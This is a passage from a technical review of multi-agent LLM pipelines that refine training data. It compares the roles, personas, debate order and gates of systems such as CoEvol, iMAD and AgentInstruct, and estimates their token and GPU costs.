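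Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the resulting data and compared this with training on answers that a model had refined without a gate. The first column of results gives the share of comparisons won on 300 tutoring questions, as judged by DeepSeek-V3.2. The other two columns give scores on parts of a separate education test.

| Training data | Wins (%) | Teaching knowledge and skills | Basic competencies |
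|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 72.5 | 57.1 |
| Answers refined once, no gate | 65.8 | 63.7 | 51.0 |
| Answers refined repeatedly, no gate | 63.1 | 65.3 | 48.6 |
| ADE | 68.9 | 73.5 | 58.6 |

Refinement without a gate made the model's tutoring answers more appealing to the judge but lowered its test scores by 6 to 9 points. Looking only at the judge's preferences would have hidden this drop. ADE avoided the drop, but it also differs from the simpler methods in its critics and its two kinds of revision, so the comparison does not show how much the gate contributed. As in CoEvol, the gate runs on the same model as the critics and writers, so it may share their errors.

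## What the roles contribute

CoEvol gives its five agents different characters and jobs, while MACA sends the same prompt to three copies of one model. Both reported large gains, so the headline results don't show whether roles are worth having.

| Case | Roles | Models | What decides the outcome | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoEvol | Two debaters, advisor, editor, judge | One | The judge | The final edited answer |
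| DebaTune | Two speakers on opposite sides | One | Nothing; the first speaker writes the final statement | That statement |
| Multiagent finetuning | Three generators, three critics | Six copies of one model, trained separately | Majority vote | Answers and revisions that match the vote |
| MACA | None | Copies of one model | Majority vote | Majority and minority responses, or the label alone |
| AgentArk | None among the debaters | One teacher in most tests, a separate checker, a smaller student | The known answer | Correct reasoning traces |
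| Data cleaning | Generator and critic | One | The generator, which accepts or rejects each criticism | None |

Only CoEvol gives its agents characters, and only multiagent finetuning trains its debaters to differ.

### Persona, task and information

The word "role" covers three separate design choices: an agent's persona, its task, and its access to information or tools. CoEvol's critical debater has the persona of a critical thinker, the task of arguing that the answer is inaccurate, and access to the other debater's review in the second round. CoEvol's ablation removed whole agents, so it can't show which of the three choices mattered.

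Motger and colleagues divide personas further into a background, a personality and a stance, which is a position the agent must defend. The stance, which DebaTune relies on, works more like a task than the other two because it changes what the agent has to argue.

In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) tested the three choices separately. They gave GPT-4o-mini, now an old and small model, data-science problems under four conditions: no role, a job title such as "data scientist" or "engineer", a procedure written with expert guidance, and a tool that summarises the dataset. The table gives F1 scores, scaled to 100, for the four classification problems. The last two columns are for agents without a job title.

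| Dataset | No role | Four job titles | Expert procedure | Data tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiFi | 37.3 | 37.3 | 67.0 | 62.0 |
| EU-IT | 35.0 | 34.8 to 35.0 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| Yelp | 41.9 | 41.9 | 96.0 | 40.8 |
| Volkert | 65.3 | 65.0 to 65.8 | 94.6 | 64.6 |

The job titles had almost no effect on the scores. The procedure raised two scores by about 30 points and one by 54, though it also brought in outside knowledge that no title could supply. The tool helped only on WiFi, where the main difficulty was knowing the data, and it lowered the score on EU-IT. When Orogat and colleagues combined the tool with a title, the WiFi score rose to as much as 78.6, while the EU-IT score ranged from 18.7 to 32.7. No title was best on both, so the differences between titles look more like variation between runs than expertise.

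### CAMEL and the origin of role-played data

Role play has been used to generate training data since *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023). One agent plays a user who gives instructions, and another plays an assistant who carries them out. In the main example, a stock trader directs a Python programmer who is building a trading program. Pairing each of 50 user occupations with each of 50 assistant occupations, and giving each pair ten tasks, produced 25,000 conversations.

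The agents, which ran on GPT-3.5, often lost track of their roles. Assistants started instructing the user, repeated the user's instruction back, or promised to do the work without doing it. Some pairs thanked each other and said goodbye in an endless loop. The prompts prohibited both agents from swapping roles, and a program ended the conversation if the assistant started giving instructions.

CAMEL's occupations also determined the topics of its conversations, which is a different use of personas from CoEvol's. An occupation can widen the range of topics in a dataset without making any single answer more accurate.

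### What personas do to answers

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* draws its debate teams from a pool of 50 characters that includes a Baroque music theorist and an extreme minimalist architect. Most experiments on accuracy use plainer prompts such as "You are an expert in biology". *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) describes earlier results as small, uneven and hard to predict.

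*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks. Expert personas helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. The harm was concentrated in particular combinations of the two. When one Gemma model played a very narrow specialist, accuracy fell in 22% of tasks and rose in 11%.

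They also gave models details that should not matter, such as a name or a favourite colour, and accuracy fell by almost 30 points in the worst case. Their measure takes the lowest score among 12 names or six colours, so some drop would appear by chance, but not one that large. Model size alone evidently doesn't determine how sensitive a model is to such details. Models with about 70 billion parameters were often affected, but *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) reports that persona effects on reasoning tests peaked in 7B models and faded almost to noise at 14B.

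*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports a clearer drawback. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, a short expert persona lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long one to 66.3%. In one example, a model was asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. It correctly answered 35/36 without a persona, but when told to be a mathematics expert, it said that nine outcomes give a total below 3, though only one does.

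The same personas helped where the form of the answer mattered. On MT-Bench, expert personas raised the score for extracting information by 0.65 points and lowered the coding score by the same amount, although each subject has only ten questions. With a "safety monitor" persona, models refused 70.9% of harmful requests on one benchmark, up from 53.2%. For models trained on another model's reasoning, an expert persona in the right subject did little or no better than a randomly chosen one, so the extra text probably mattered more than the expertise.

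Fine-tuning data consists mostly of open-ended answers. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested role prompts on 1,140 open-ended questions. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them from 1 to 5 on six qualities. An expert role chosen to suit the question raised the depth score from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered the clarity score from 4.90 to 4.55. The average score barely changed, from 4.39 to 4.38. Roles helped more with requests for advice than with requests for explanations.

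The answers written in role were also much longer. If a pipeline's judge favours length or detail, a persona could win comparisons without improving the content. Hu and colleagues guard against some of this in their training method, PRISM. A model answers with and without a persona, PRISM compares the two answers in both orders, and the model is trained on the persona's behaviour only where the persona's answer wins. A learned gate then switches that behaviour off for other questions. They report better scores on preference and safety with no loss of accuracy on knowledge questions.

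### A reviewer's veto

There is more evidence for giving agents tasks than for giving them personas, but tasks can also do harm. Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, gave three copies of a model separate tasks, as planner, executor and reviewer. They then replaced the task prompts with one shared prompt, which asked each agent to continue the work and give its current best answer. They kept everything else the same, including the number of calls. They tested gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-120b on competition mathematics and college science problems, and Llama-3.3-70B on mathematics only.

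Unlike CAMEL's agents, these models mostly kept to their assigned jobs. On the mathematics problems, when the agents had jobs, all three gave their own answer in at most 12% of first passes, compared with at least 85% when they had none. But the jobs did not make the first submitted answer more accurate. Accuracy was the same with and without jobs for gemma-4, about the same for Llama, and five points higher without jobs for gpt-oss.

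The teams differed more after a wrong answer. If the third agent approved an answer, the team submitted it to an evaluator that had the solution, and the evaluator returned a hint if the answer was wrong. With gemma-4, the team with jobs corrected 22% of the mathematics problems it first got wrong, compared with 61% for the team without jobs. The reviewer on the team with jobs often refused to submit anything. That team averaged 1.27 submissions per failed problem, compared with 3.20 for the team without jobs, and submitted nothing on 84 of 316.

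Yang and colleagues then kept the job prompts but submitted the answer after every pass, whatever the reviewer decided. On a subset of 400 problems, the share corrected rose from 20% to 61%, about as high as without job prompts. This was a single run with one model, but it is good evidence that the reviewer's veto caused most of the harm in this experiment.

CoEvol and ADE, the system for refining tutoring answers, also use a gate, and in ADE a stricter process was associated with better test scores. In both systems, however, the gate decides whether to keep a revision that nothing else will check. In Yang and colleagues' test, the gate decided which candidates reached an evaluator that had the right answer. A designer who has an answer key should check every candidate against it, as AgentArk does, unless the checks are expensive.

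Making the roles stricter did not help accuracy much. Yang and colleagues used a message format that gave the planner no place to write an answer. This kept the planner from answering, but 8 to 17% of runs never finished because an agent kept producing invalid output. Final accuracy changed by −2.3 to +1.8 points.

### Speaking order and what agents read

An agent's place in a debate can matter even when the agent has no character or special job. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses "role" to mean an agent's viewpoint and its position in the order. Ten agents answered a question, then each read the others' answers and updated its own. When the researchers put correct answers last, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on logic puzzles rose from 70.4% to 81.8%.

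This arrangement requires knowing which answers are correct. The practical version instead puts the answer with the most agreement last. It raised the score only to 72.0%, and across nine models and three tests it added between 0 and 9.6 points in nearly every case. It also gives the majority more influence, so in a system like MACA it could turn a shared mistake into an even more confident label.

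Later answers had more influence whether they were right or wrong. When a debate began with 40 correct agents, adding 20 wrong ones at the end changed accuracy by about half. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports the opposite, a bias towards the first speaker, in debates where agents speak in turn. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the procedure, so it is safer to shuffle the order than to guess which position is strongest. The same paper found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, working alone, had an accuracy between 52.0% and 53.5% when prompted to be more or less agreeable or extraverted, against 52.6% with no assigned personality. Any effect of personality on those debates would therefore have to come mainly from how the agents interact.

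What agents can read affects how quickly they agree. In *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, Zargari Marandi (2026) had three different models, with neutral names and no personas, discuss 20 economic events under several sets of rules. In one version, the agents read only what others had written in the current round. In another, they read only the previous round. A third added a judge that reordered the agents and silenced the lowest-ranked one.

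The judge's version produced the most agreement, measured as the fall in the variance of the agents' forecasts between rounds:

$$\text{consensus} = 1 - \frac{\text{variance in the last round}}{\text{variance in the first round}}$$

with negative values counted as zero. It scored 0.29 higher than the version without the judge. Part of that may come from silencing an agent whose forecast was far from the others. Agents that read nobody else's text used the most varied wording. The study did not measure whether the forecasts were accurate, so it is no reason to prefer the rules that produce agreement fastest. For training data, lost variety may be the greater concern.

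### Critics kept apart: AMEND

*AMEND* (Wang, 2026) rewrites offensive sentences in civil language while trying to preserve their meaning. Three editors propose rewrites. One changes as few words as possible, another changes the tone, and the third paraphrases the whole sentence. Three critics then score each rewrite separately for toxicity, meaning and fluency, without seeing one another's verdicts or knowing which editor wrote it.

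A rewrite must score at least 0.72 for meaning and 0.70 for fluency. Among those that pass, the program chooses the one with the highest value of

$$U = 0.55\,(1-T) + 0.30\,S + 0.15\,F,$$

where $T$, $S$ and $F$ are the scores for toxicity, meaning and fluency. A harmless sentence about something else therefore can't win just by being harmless.

Choosing among the three editors' rewrites scored 0.589 on 100 sentences, compared with 0.539 for the best single editor. The score combines a search for listed offensive words, overlap with a human rewrite and a simple fluency check, so it would miss subtler insults. Up to two further rounds added only 0.006, which could be chance.

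The program chose the minimal editor's text in 57% of cases, although that editor scored lowest when used alone. Its rewrites overlapped most with the human versions, but about 41% still contained offensive words, and the program could choose another editor's text when the minimal editor failed. This is the pattern expected if specialisation helps, but Wang did not compare the three editors with three attempts by one editor, so some of the gain may come from having more candidates.

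Wang also did not compare isolated critics with critics who could read one another's comments. Isolation is a reasonable idea, since agents in a debate often give in to a wrong majority, and Wang cites an earlier study in which checking worked better in isolation. It prevents one critic from swaying another, but the editors and critics all run on the same small Qwen model, so if the model misses an insult in one role, it may miss it in every role.

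### Shared blind spots and mixed models

A persona changes an agent's prompt but not its weights. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, notes that agents built on one model have very similar reasoning ability. A prompt may change which facts or methods an agent uses, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

If three agents each get 30% of questions wrong and their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of questions. If the agents are copies of one model and two thirds of their errors come from gaps they share, all three are wrong on at least 20%. On those questions, no agent starts with the right answer, and a critic with the same gap may approve the mistake.

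Mixing models can reduce this overlap, though models trained on similar data may still share errors. It also makes the choice of model for each role matter. *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) found that a model's accuracy when working alone was a poor guide to this choice. On one visual test, Claude alone did worse than Pixtral, an open model from Mistral, but debates between Claude agents did better than debates between Pixtral agents under one procedure and worse under another. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that models differed little as planners or as aggregators, which combine answers, but much more as revisers. If only one role can have a stronger or different model, the reviser is a sensible choice.

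Adding models does not guarantee better training data. AgentArk's student models improved only slightly with a mix of five teachers, and the improvement may have come from the variety of teachers, from some of them being better, or both.

Training can also make agents differ. Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-OPD*, start with two copies of a small model and have a larger teacher score each token they write. The teacher scores it twice, once under the agent's own role and once under the other agent's:

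$$A_{\text{role}} = \ln p_{\text{teacher}}(\text{token} \mid \text{own role}) - \ln p_{\text{teacher}}(\text{token} \mid \text{other role})$$

A positive value encourages text that suits the agent's job, and a negative value discourages text that belongs to its partner. When the value is near zero, training relies mainly on the ordinary signal, so both agents still learn what both need. With 4B models, the full method raised the pair's score on a coding test from 24.6% with role prompts alone to 32.1%, compared with 28.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Specialisation accounts for only part of the gain, because the method also gives the teacher information about which agent caused earlier disagreements. In *NeuroMAS* (2026), agents trained together developed different functions without role prompts, so designers may not need to specify the division of labour.

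### Choosing the number and kind of roles

A reasonable starting point is one agent that writes and one that checks, where the checker has something the writer lacks, such as a tool, an answer key or different weights. The checker's prompt should describe a procedure in detail. The checker's character matters much less. In the data-cleaning study, all six critic prompts, though very different, helped with one task and hurt another.

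Adding editors is worth trying when they use different methods and a selector can choose between their drafts. In AMEND, the paraphraser supplied only 7% of the chosen rewrites, so two editors might have done almost as well as three. A fair test of a role is to remove it and use its calls for more drafts from the remaining agents. Designers should also test the pipeline with the character descriptions deleted and the tasks kept, which CoEvol does not do. The main evidence for using as many as five roles is CoEvol's scores on AlpacaEval, which also favors longer answers.

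## Counting the compute of repeated refinement

Each role added to a pipeline requires at least one more model call. In a debate, the added role also makes the other calls longer, because agents read one another's text. A developer can estimate both effects before running the pipeline.

### Tokens written and tokens read

Suppose $N$ agents debate for $R$ rounds. The question and instructions take $p$ tokens, and each answer takes $t$ tokens. Every agent writes once per round, so

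$$\text{written} = N R\, t$$

Every call reads the prompt. From the second round on, each agent also reads all $N$ answers from the round before, including its own:

$$\text{read} = N R\, p + N^2 (R-1)\, t$$

If the agents reread the full transcript instead of only the last round, $R-1$ becomes $R(R-1)/2$. The table uses a 200-token prompt and 400-token answers.

| Procedure | Calls | Tokens written | Tokens read |
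|---|---|---|---|
| Nine separate answers | 9 | 3,600 | 1,800 |
| Three agents, three rounds | 9 | 3,600 | 9,000 |
| The same, with the full transcript | 9 | 3,600 | 12,600 |
| Fifteen separate answers | 15 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Five agents, three rounds | 15 | 6,000 | 23,000 |
| The same, with the full transcript | 15 | 6,000 | 33,000 |

The number of tokens written grows in proportion to the number of agents, but the number reread grows with the square of the number of agents. Having agents read the full transcript adds little over three rounds but a lot over six. Over six rounds, three agents would read 57,600 tokens with the full transcript and 21,600 without it.

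The number of calls is therefore a poor measure of what a debate costs. A model writes tokens one at a time but can read a prompt in parallel, so written tokens usually cost more than read ones. The three-agent debate in the table costs about as much as 12 separate answers if written tokens cost five times as much, and as much as 21 if both kinds cost the same.

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before a short answer, and the other agents read only the answer. If each agent writes 4,000 tokens and shares 400, the three-agent debate writes 36,000 tokens and still reads 9,000. Rereading then adds much less compute than the reasoning does.

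Extra agents may also contribute little that is new. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, treat each answer as an equally reliable but noisy estimate of the truth, with a correlation $\rho$ between any two. The debate's $N$ answers are then worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, four agents are worth 1.6 independent answers and eight are worth 1.8. Going from four to eight doubles the writing and quadruples the rereading, for about a fifth of an answer. The model leaves out the possibility that agents correct one another, so it describes the value of the answers going into a debate and not the result.

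Measured token use is consistent with the formulas. Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, ran a three-agent debate with fixed roles on six sets of questions, three of them about images. The debate used 3.9 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single answer. A five-agent method used 16 to 26 times as many, even though it splits the agents into groups to limit what each one reads. It was less accurate than the three-agent debate on five of the six sets.

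### CoEvol's calls and GPU time

One CoEvol iteration takes eight calls: four by the debaters, one each by the advisor and editor, and two by the judge. An item can therefore take up to 24. The prompts that Li and colleagues print show what each agent rereads. Leaving out the fixed wording of the prompts,

$$\text{read} \approx 8(q+a) + 8d + s + 2a', \qquad \text{written} = 4d + s + a' + 2v$$

where $q$ is the length of the instruction, $a$ the old answer, $a'$ the new one, $d$ a debate text, $s$ the advisor's suggestions and $v$ a verdict. Every agent reads the original item on every call. The first-round reviews are read three times each, since both debaters keep their own in their message history.

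This estimate for the selected single-turn data uses the average answer lengths before and after Mixtral's edits, 525 and 669 tokens. It assumes 100 tokens for the instruction, 300 for each debate text, and 100 each for the suggestions and the two verdicts. Each iteration then processes about 8,800 input tokens and generates about 2,200. The new answer makes up less than a third of the generated text and enters the training set only if the judge accepts it.

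Refining 6,000 of these items took about 30 hours on four A100 chips, or 120 GPU-hours. That is 72 GPU-seconds per item. At the same rate, a million items would take 20,000 GPU-hours, or nearly seven months on the same four chips. For each dollar of hourly rent per chip, refinement costs 2 cents per item, or $20,000 for the million.

Token prices give a more recent estimate. *AutoSFT* (2026) describes an agent system that designs fine-tuning data, trains on it and tries again. Each round uses about 260 million tokens and costs about $95, or 37 cents per million tokens read and written. At that price, the example iteration costs 0.4 cents, and a million items cost roughly $4,000 with one iteration each or $12,000 with three. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because AutoSFT and CoEvol may read and write tokens in different proportions. They suggest that a well-funded developer can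 afford CoEvol's procedure, and that it is harder to determine what else the same calls could produce.

### What each added stage buys

The next table lists the calls per item beside the ablation scores reported earlier. The scores all come from LLaMA2-7B, an old base model, trained on GPT-3.5's edits.

| Version of the pipeline | Calls per item | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched answers | 0 | 2.28 | 8.31 |
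| Editor alone | 1 | 4.05 | 26.15 |
| Advisor and editor | 2 | 4.09 | 30.17 |
| Debaters, advisor and editor | 6 | 4.17 | 38.25 |
| Full CoEvol | 8 to 24 | 4.32 | 43.55 |

The judge rejected the first edit for 23% of these items, so their refinement stopped after eight calls. The others took 16 or 24 calls, so the average was between 14 and 20.

The editor's single call adds 17.8 points on AlpacaEval, and the advisor's adds 4.0. The debate adds about two points per call, and the judge with its further iterations adds about half a point per call. Length bias may inflate these figures. On MT-Bench, the debate adds only 0.02 points per call.

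Six calls on each of 9,000 items make 54,000 calls, which would also have been enough for the editor alone to rewrite all 52,000 answers in Alpaca. CoEvol's experiments do not include this rewritten set. Training on it would take nearly six times as much compute as training on the 9,000 items, but given how much the single edit achieved, it is the obvious alternative to adding a debate.

### Ways to save, and what they save

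Some methods reduce the number of tokens. Others leave it unchanged and reduce only the price or the waiting time.

| Method | Tokens written | Tokens read | Price and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | Fewer | Fewer | Both fall |
| Debating only doubtful items | Fewer | Fewer | Both fall |
| Passing on fewer answers | Slightly more, for the filter | Fewer, mainly in large groups | Delay rises slightly |
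| Learning the depth for each task | Depends on the depth found | Depends on the depth found | Both follow the number of calls |
| Training agents to write less | Fewer | Fewer | Both fall, after a training cost |
| Caching prompts | Same | Same | Both can fall |
| Processing in batches | Same | Same | Price falls, delay can rise |

Early stopping is the simplest saving to add. In the three-agent example, the third round accounts for a third of the writing and almost half of the reading. If all agents agree after the first round and the debate ends there, they write 1,200 tokens and read 600 in total. Nguyen and colleagues found that most debate methods improved mainly in the first rounds and then levelled off, so later rounds are usually the ones to cut.

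How much is lost by stopping a debate early depends on the kind of training data. If the first round is unanimous, a system like MACA has no minority response to contrast with the majority, so another round of agreement would not help it produce preference pairs. But if the agents are unanimously wrong, stopping takes away their chance to notice the mistake. In RedDebate, stopping debates early made the lessons slightly less effective.

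CoEvol's stopping rule saves less compute than it might because the judge decides last, so an item that keeps its original answer has already used eight calls. With GPT-3.5 as the agents, 56% of the selected multi-turn items kept their original answers. A check before the debate could avoid many of these calls.

### Debating only the doubtful items

iMAD makes such a check with a small classifier:

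1. One agent answers the question, argues for a plausible alternative, and states its confidence in each.
2. A program extracts 41 features from the text, including hedging words, readability scores and counts of nouns and verbs.
3. The classifier combines them with the stated confidence into a score $p$ between 0 and 1. A high score means that a debate is probably unnecessary, either because the answer is right or because a debate would not fix it.
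4. If $p$ is below 0.7, the three-agent debate begins. Otherwise the first answer stands.

Fan and colleagues avoided using stated confidence alone because wrong answers often came with high confidence. Their main training loss punishes confident mistakes:

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} -(1-p)^2 \ln p & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -2p^2 \ln(1-p) & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

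The penalty for a wrong answer with a score of 0.9 is 3.7, twice the penalty for a right answer with a score of 0.1. Two further terms push the score towards observed accuracy and penalise high scores for hesitant reasoning. The classifier was trained on two question sets that were not in the test.

The agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model. Each cell gives accuracy and the average number of tokens per question.

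| Test | Single answer | Debate on everything | iMAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 76.6%, 653 | 81.9%, 4,034 | 82.0%, 1,300 |
| MMLU (professional exams) | 86.8%, 764 | 89.5%, 3,348 | 89.2%, 1,010 |
| GSM8K | 71.3%, 618 | 76.4%, 3,446 | 84.8%, 1,025 |
| OKVQA (images and outside knowledge) | 88.3%, 1,945 | 89.8%, 7,803 | 90.3%, 2,601 |
| VQA-v2 (images) | 77.5%, 2,245 | 81.0%, 8,796 | 81.3%, 3,489 |
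| ScienceQA (images and school science) | 86.0%, 1,720 | 89.4%, 6,777 | 90.8%, 2,893 |

iMAD used 57 to 70% fewer tokens than debating every question, with similar or better accuracy. The headline saving of 92% is relative to the five-agent method. Depending on the test, iMAD started a debate for only 4 to 22% of questions and caught 47 to 85% of the errors that a debate would have fixed.

Using a classifier to choose which questions to debate can beat debating every question, because debate also makes some right answers wrong. On GSM8K, debating every question corrected 19.1% of the answers and changed 14.0% from right to wrong. The classifier skipped most of the harmful debates and kept most of the useful ones.

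The GSM8K result needs some caution, though. The single-answer score of 71.3% is well below the 88% that the small Qwen3-8B achieved untrained in the AgentArk experiments, perhaps because Fan and colleagues limited responses to 512 tokens. The token count also looks too low. Debating 21.9% of the questions at 3,446 tokens each adds 755 tokens to the average, so the total with the first answer should be at least 1,370, unless the debate reuses that answer. The other five tests, which show a smaller gain in accuracy and a similar saving, are a better guide.

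A refinement pipeline could use the same filter to send only weak answers to the debaters. But the classifier needs examples with known correct answers, and for open-ended responses a developer would first have to decide what counts as an error. The method also detects only hesitation, so confident mistakes would go into the training set unexamined.

### Passing on less text

Diversity-Aware Retention, the method in *Hear Both Sides*, reduces how much the agents read. After each round, a filter agent looks at all the answers and the majority vote, then lists the answers that disagree most with the vote and with each other. A program passes those answers on unchanged. Asking the filter to copy out the answers worked much worse, because the small models altered or lost text.

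The filter passed on up to 32% fewer answers, but the saving in tokens is smaller because all the agents still write in full and the filter has to read everything. Four agents in an ordinary debate read 15,200 tokens over three rounds of answers, given the token lengths used above. Passing on 68% of the answers lowers that to 11,100, but a filter that runs once between rounds reads another 3,600, so the net saving is 3%. With eight agents, it is 17%. Filtering also made debates 3 to 14% slower.

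A better reason to use it is accuracy. With four small models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, its average score over six tests was 2 to 10 points higher than that of ordinary debate. Nguyen and colleagues report the better of two rounds for each debate method, which somewhat inflates the scores on both sides of this comparison.

Shorter messages save more, because $t$ appears in both formulas. Halving it halves the writing and the rereading together. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMA*, train agents to be brief by scoring whole conversations:

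$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda_{1} R_{\text{token}} + \frac{\lambda_{2}}{R_{\text{loss}}}$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ measures whether the answer is right. $R_{\text{token}}$ is the conversation's length divided by that of the longest attempt at the same question. $R_{\text{loss}}$ is high when the original model assigns the text a low probability, so the last term discourages the agents from inventing unreadable shorthand. The settings $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ determine how much brevity and readability count. The model repeatedly generates conversations and trains on the best of them or on pairs of better and worse turns.

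The table compares ordinary debate between untrained copies of Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, with a solver and critic trained by alternating fine-tuning and DPO.

| Test | Ordinary debate | After training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 29.8%, 1,518 tokens | 29.3%, 488 tokens |
| GSM8K | 72.5%, 515 tokens | 80.4%, 247 tokens |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 71.4%, 478 tokens | 77.1%, 88 tokens |
| MMLU | 51.5%, 517 tokens | 60.2%, 57 tokens |

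Training on the tasks accounts for some of the higher accuracy. To measure the effect of brevity, Chen and colleagues removed the length term from the reward. On ARC-Challenge, the conversations became four times as long and accuracy stayed the same. On questions that require combining facts from two documents, the version trained only with DPO scored 66.1 with the length term and 72.9 without it, so short messages can leave out information the partner needs.

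The training took about 12 hours on eight A100 chips for most tasks, or about 96 GPU-hours. If it halved CoEvol's 72 GPU-seconds per item, it would take 9,600 items to save as much compute as the training used. The saving might not carry over to every kind of data, since agents trained on MATH stayed efficient on GSM8K but transferred poorly to ARC-Challenge. A developer who wants detailed training answers should reward brevity in the debaters but not in the editor.

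### Learning how many revisions a task needs

CoEvol uses the same limit of three iterations for every dataset. *Streamlined Reflective Evolution for Task-Adaptive Self-Refinement Pipelines* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) uses a search to choose the depth. The search starts with a single prompt asking the model to solve the problem. At each step, it rewrites a prompt, adds a revision stage, or splits an overloaded prompt into two stages. It uses a set of questions with known answers to select which versions to keep, and returns the earliest version with the best score in its line of descent. The chosen pipeline then stays fixed for the task.

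Across five benchmarks, the search selected two calls per question for Qwen3.5-9B, which averaged 51.2%. A fixed loop of criticism and revision with up to seven calls averaged 46.5%, and a single answer averaged 42.6%. With GPT-4.1-mini, the search selected three calls and averaged 49.0%, compared with 44.6% for the fixed loop. When the search could not split prompts, it kept a single call for Qwen on two of the five benchmarks because further stages did not help.

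Zhou and Cheng did not match the budgets of their search and the fixed loop. The search also used known answers to learn task-specific instructions, which the fixed loop did not have. The result therefore reflects good instructions as much as the choice of depth.

The search also uses compute. It tested up to 20 versions on perhaps 300 questions each, with two calls per question, for a total of up to 12,000 calls. Saving five calls per item would make up for these after 2,400 items, so the method is worthwhile for a large dataset but not for a small one.

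### Caches and batches

Prompt caching keeps the model's intermediate results for a stretch of text, so that a later call beginning with the same text can skip that work. In the three-agent debate, all nine calls share the question, and all three agents in a round could read the same answers in the same order. Then only 2,600 of the 9,000 read tokens are new:

$$p + N(R-1)\,t = 200 + 3 \times 2 \times 400$$

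The agents still read the same number of tokens, but the computation, the price or both can fall.

A cache can reuse shared text only if that text comes at the start of the prompt. CoEvol's prompts begin with each agent's role, so the item that follows has to be processed again for each agent. The exceptions are the debaters' second round, which continues the same message history, and the judge's second verdict, whose prompt matches the first up to the two answers. Putting the item before the role would let all eight calls share the cached item, but nobody has tested whether the agents would then follow their roles as well as they do now.

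Batch processing runs many items together, so each chip spends less time idle. Providers may also charge less for work that can wait. This suits training data, since no user is waiting for an answer. But the stages of a debate must run in order. CoEvol has five stages per iteration: two debate rounds, advice, editing and judging. Three iterations therefore require 15 batches in sequence, which could take up to 15 days if each batch took up to a day.

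### When one round of debates repays itself

Debating once and training a model on the result costs more at the start and less at every later use. If $D$ is the cost of the training debates and $T$ that of the training, the data repays itself after

$$n = \frac{D + T}{c_{\text{debate}} - c_{\text{alone}}}$$

questions, where $c_{\text{debate}}$ is the cost of answering one question by debate and $c_{\text{alone}}$ the cost of a single answer.

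*iMAD* reports 4,034 tokens per debate on MedQA, so 10,000 training debates would use 40.3 million tokens. A model that answers alone saves 3,381 tokens per question, which offsets the training debates after about 12,000 questions. This is close to the number of training debates because skipping a debate saves most of its tokens. Fine-tuning for three passes over answers of 653 tokens processes another 20 million tokens. Training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as reading, so including fine-tuning raises the number of questions needed to about 29,000.

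However, the comparison with full debate favors the trained model. With iMAD's filter, a developer could use 1,300 tokens per question instead. The trained model would then use only 647 fewer tokens per question, and it would take about 153,000 questions to break even. Any method that reduces the tokens needed for debate at the time of use makes the one-off data harder to justify on compute alone.

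AgentArk uses debates between larger models on about 342,000 questions, so its break-even point is somewhat above 342,000 later questions. A service that answers a million questions a day would reach that point within hours, but a small research project might never reach it.

These calculations assume that the trained model answers as well as the debate. In multiagent finetuning, a single trained model kept only about a fifth of the full method's gain on MATH and less than half on GSM8K. A user who needs the remaining accuracy still has to run debates, so the training saves no compute on those questions.

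### Role-based pipelines at industrial scale

The largest published pipelines use many roles but little argument. Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues (2024), in *AgentInstruct*, describe a Microsoft system that generated about 22 million instructions covering 17 skills, from reading comprehension to tool use. It begins with raw documents and code and does not need an existing set of questions. Groups of agents handle three stages:

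1. One agent turns a document into a more useful form. In the printed example, a web page about uric acid becomes a short argument that high levels may increase the risk of heart disease.
2. Another writes a task from it, such as a multiple-choice question on what would strengthen the argument. The reading-comprehension stage has 43 question types.
3. A suggester proposes ways to make the task harder, and an editor carries them out. Here the suggester asks for a tempting wrong option, and the editor adds a study that links uric acid with other risk factors without showing that it causes disease.

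The last pair resembles CoEvol's advisor and editor, but it refines the question instead of the answer.

Mitra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the new data plus 3.8 million older examples. Compared with training on the older examples alone, adding the new data raised the model's score on GSM8K from 74.3% to 83.1%, on MMLU from 60.3% to 70.0%, and on AlpacaEval from 13.5% to 24.8%. Its score on graduate-level science questions barely changed, from 27.7% to 28.1%. The comparison does not separate the effect of the agents from the effect of training on nearly seven times as much data, written with the help of GPT-4.

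The fine-tuning ran on 152 A100 chips for about 200 hours, or 30,400 GPU-hours. If each of the 22 million items had needed CoEvol's 72 GPU-seconds, generating them would have taken 440,000 GPU-hours, about 14 times as much as the fine-tuning.

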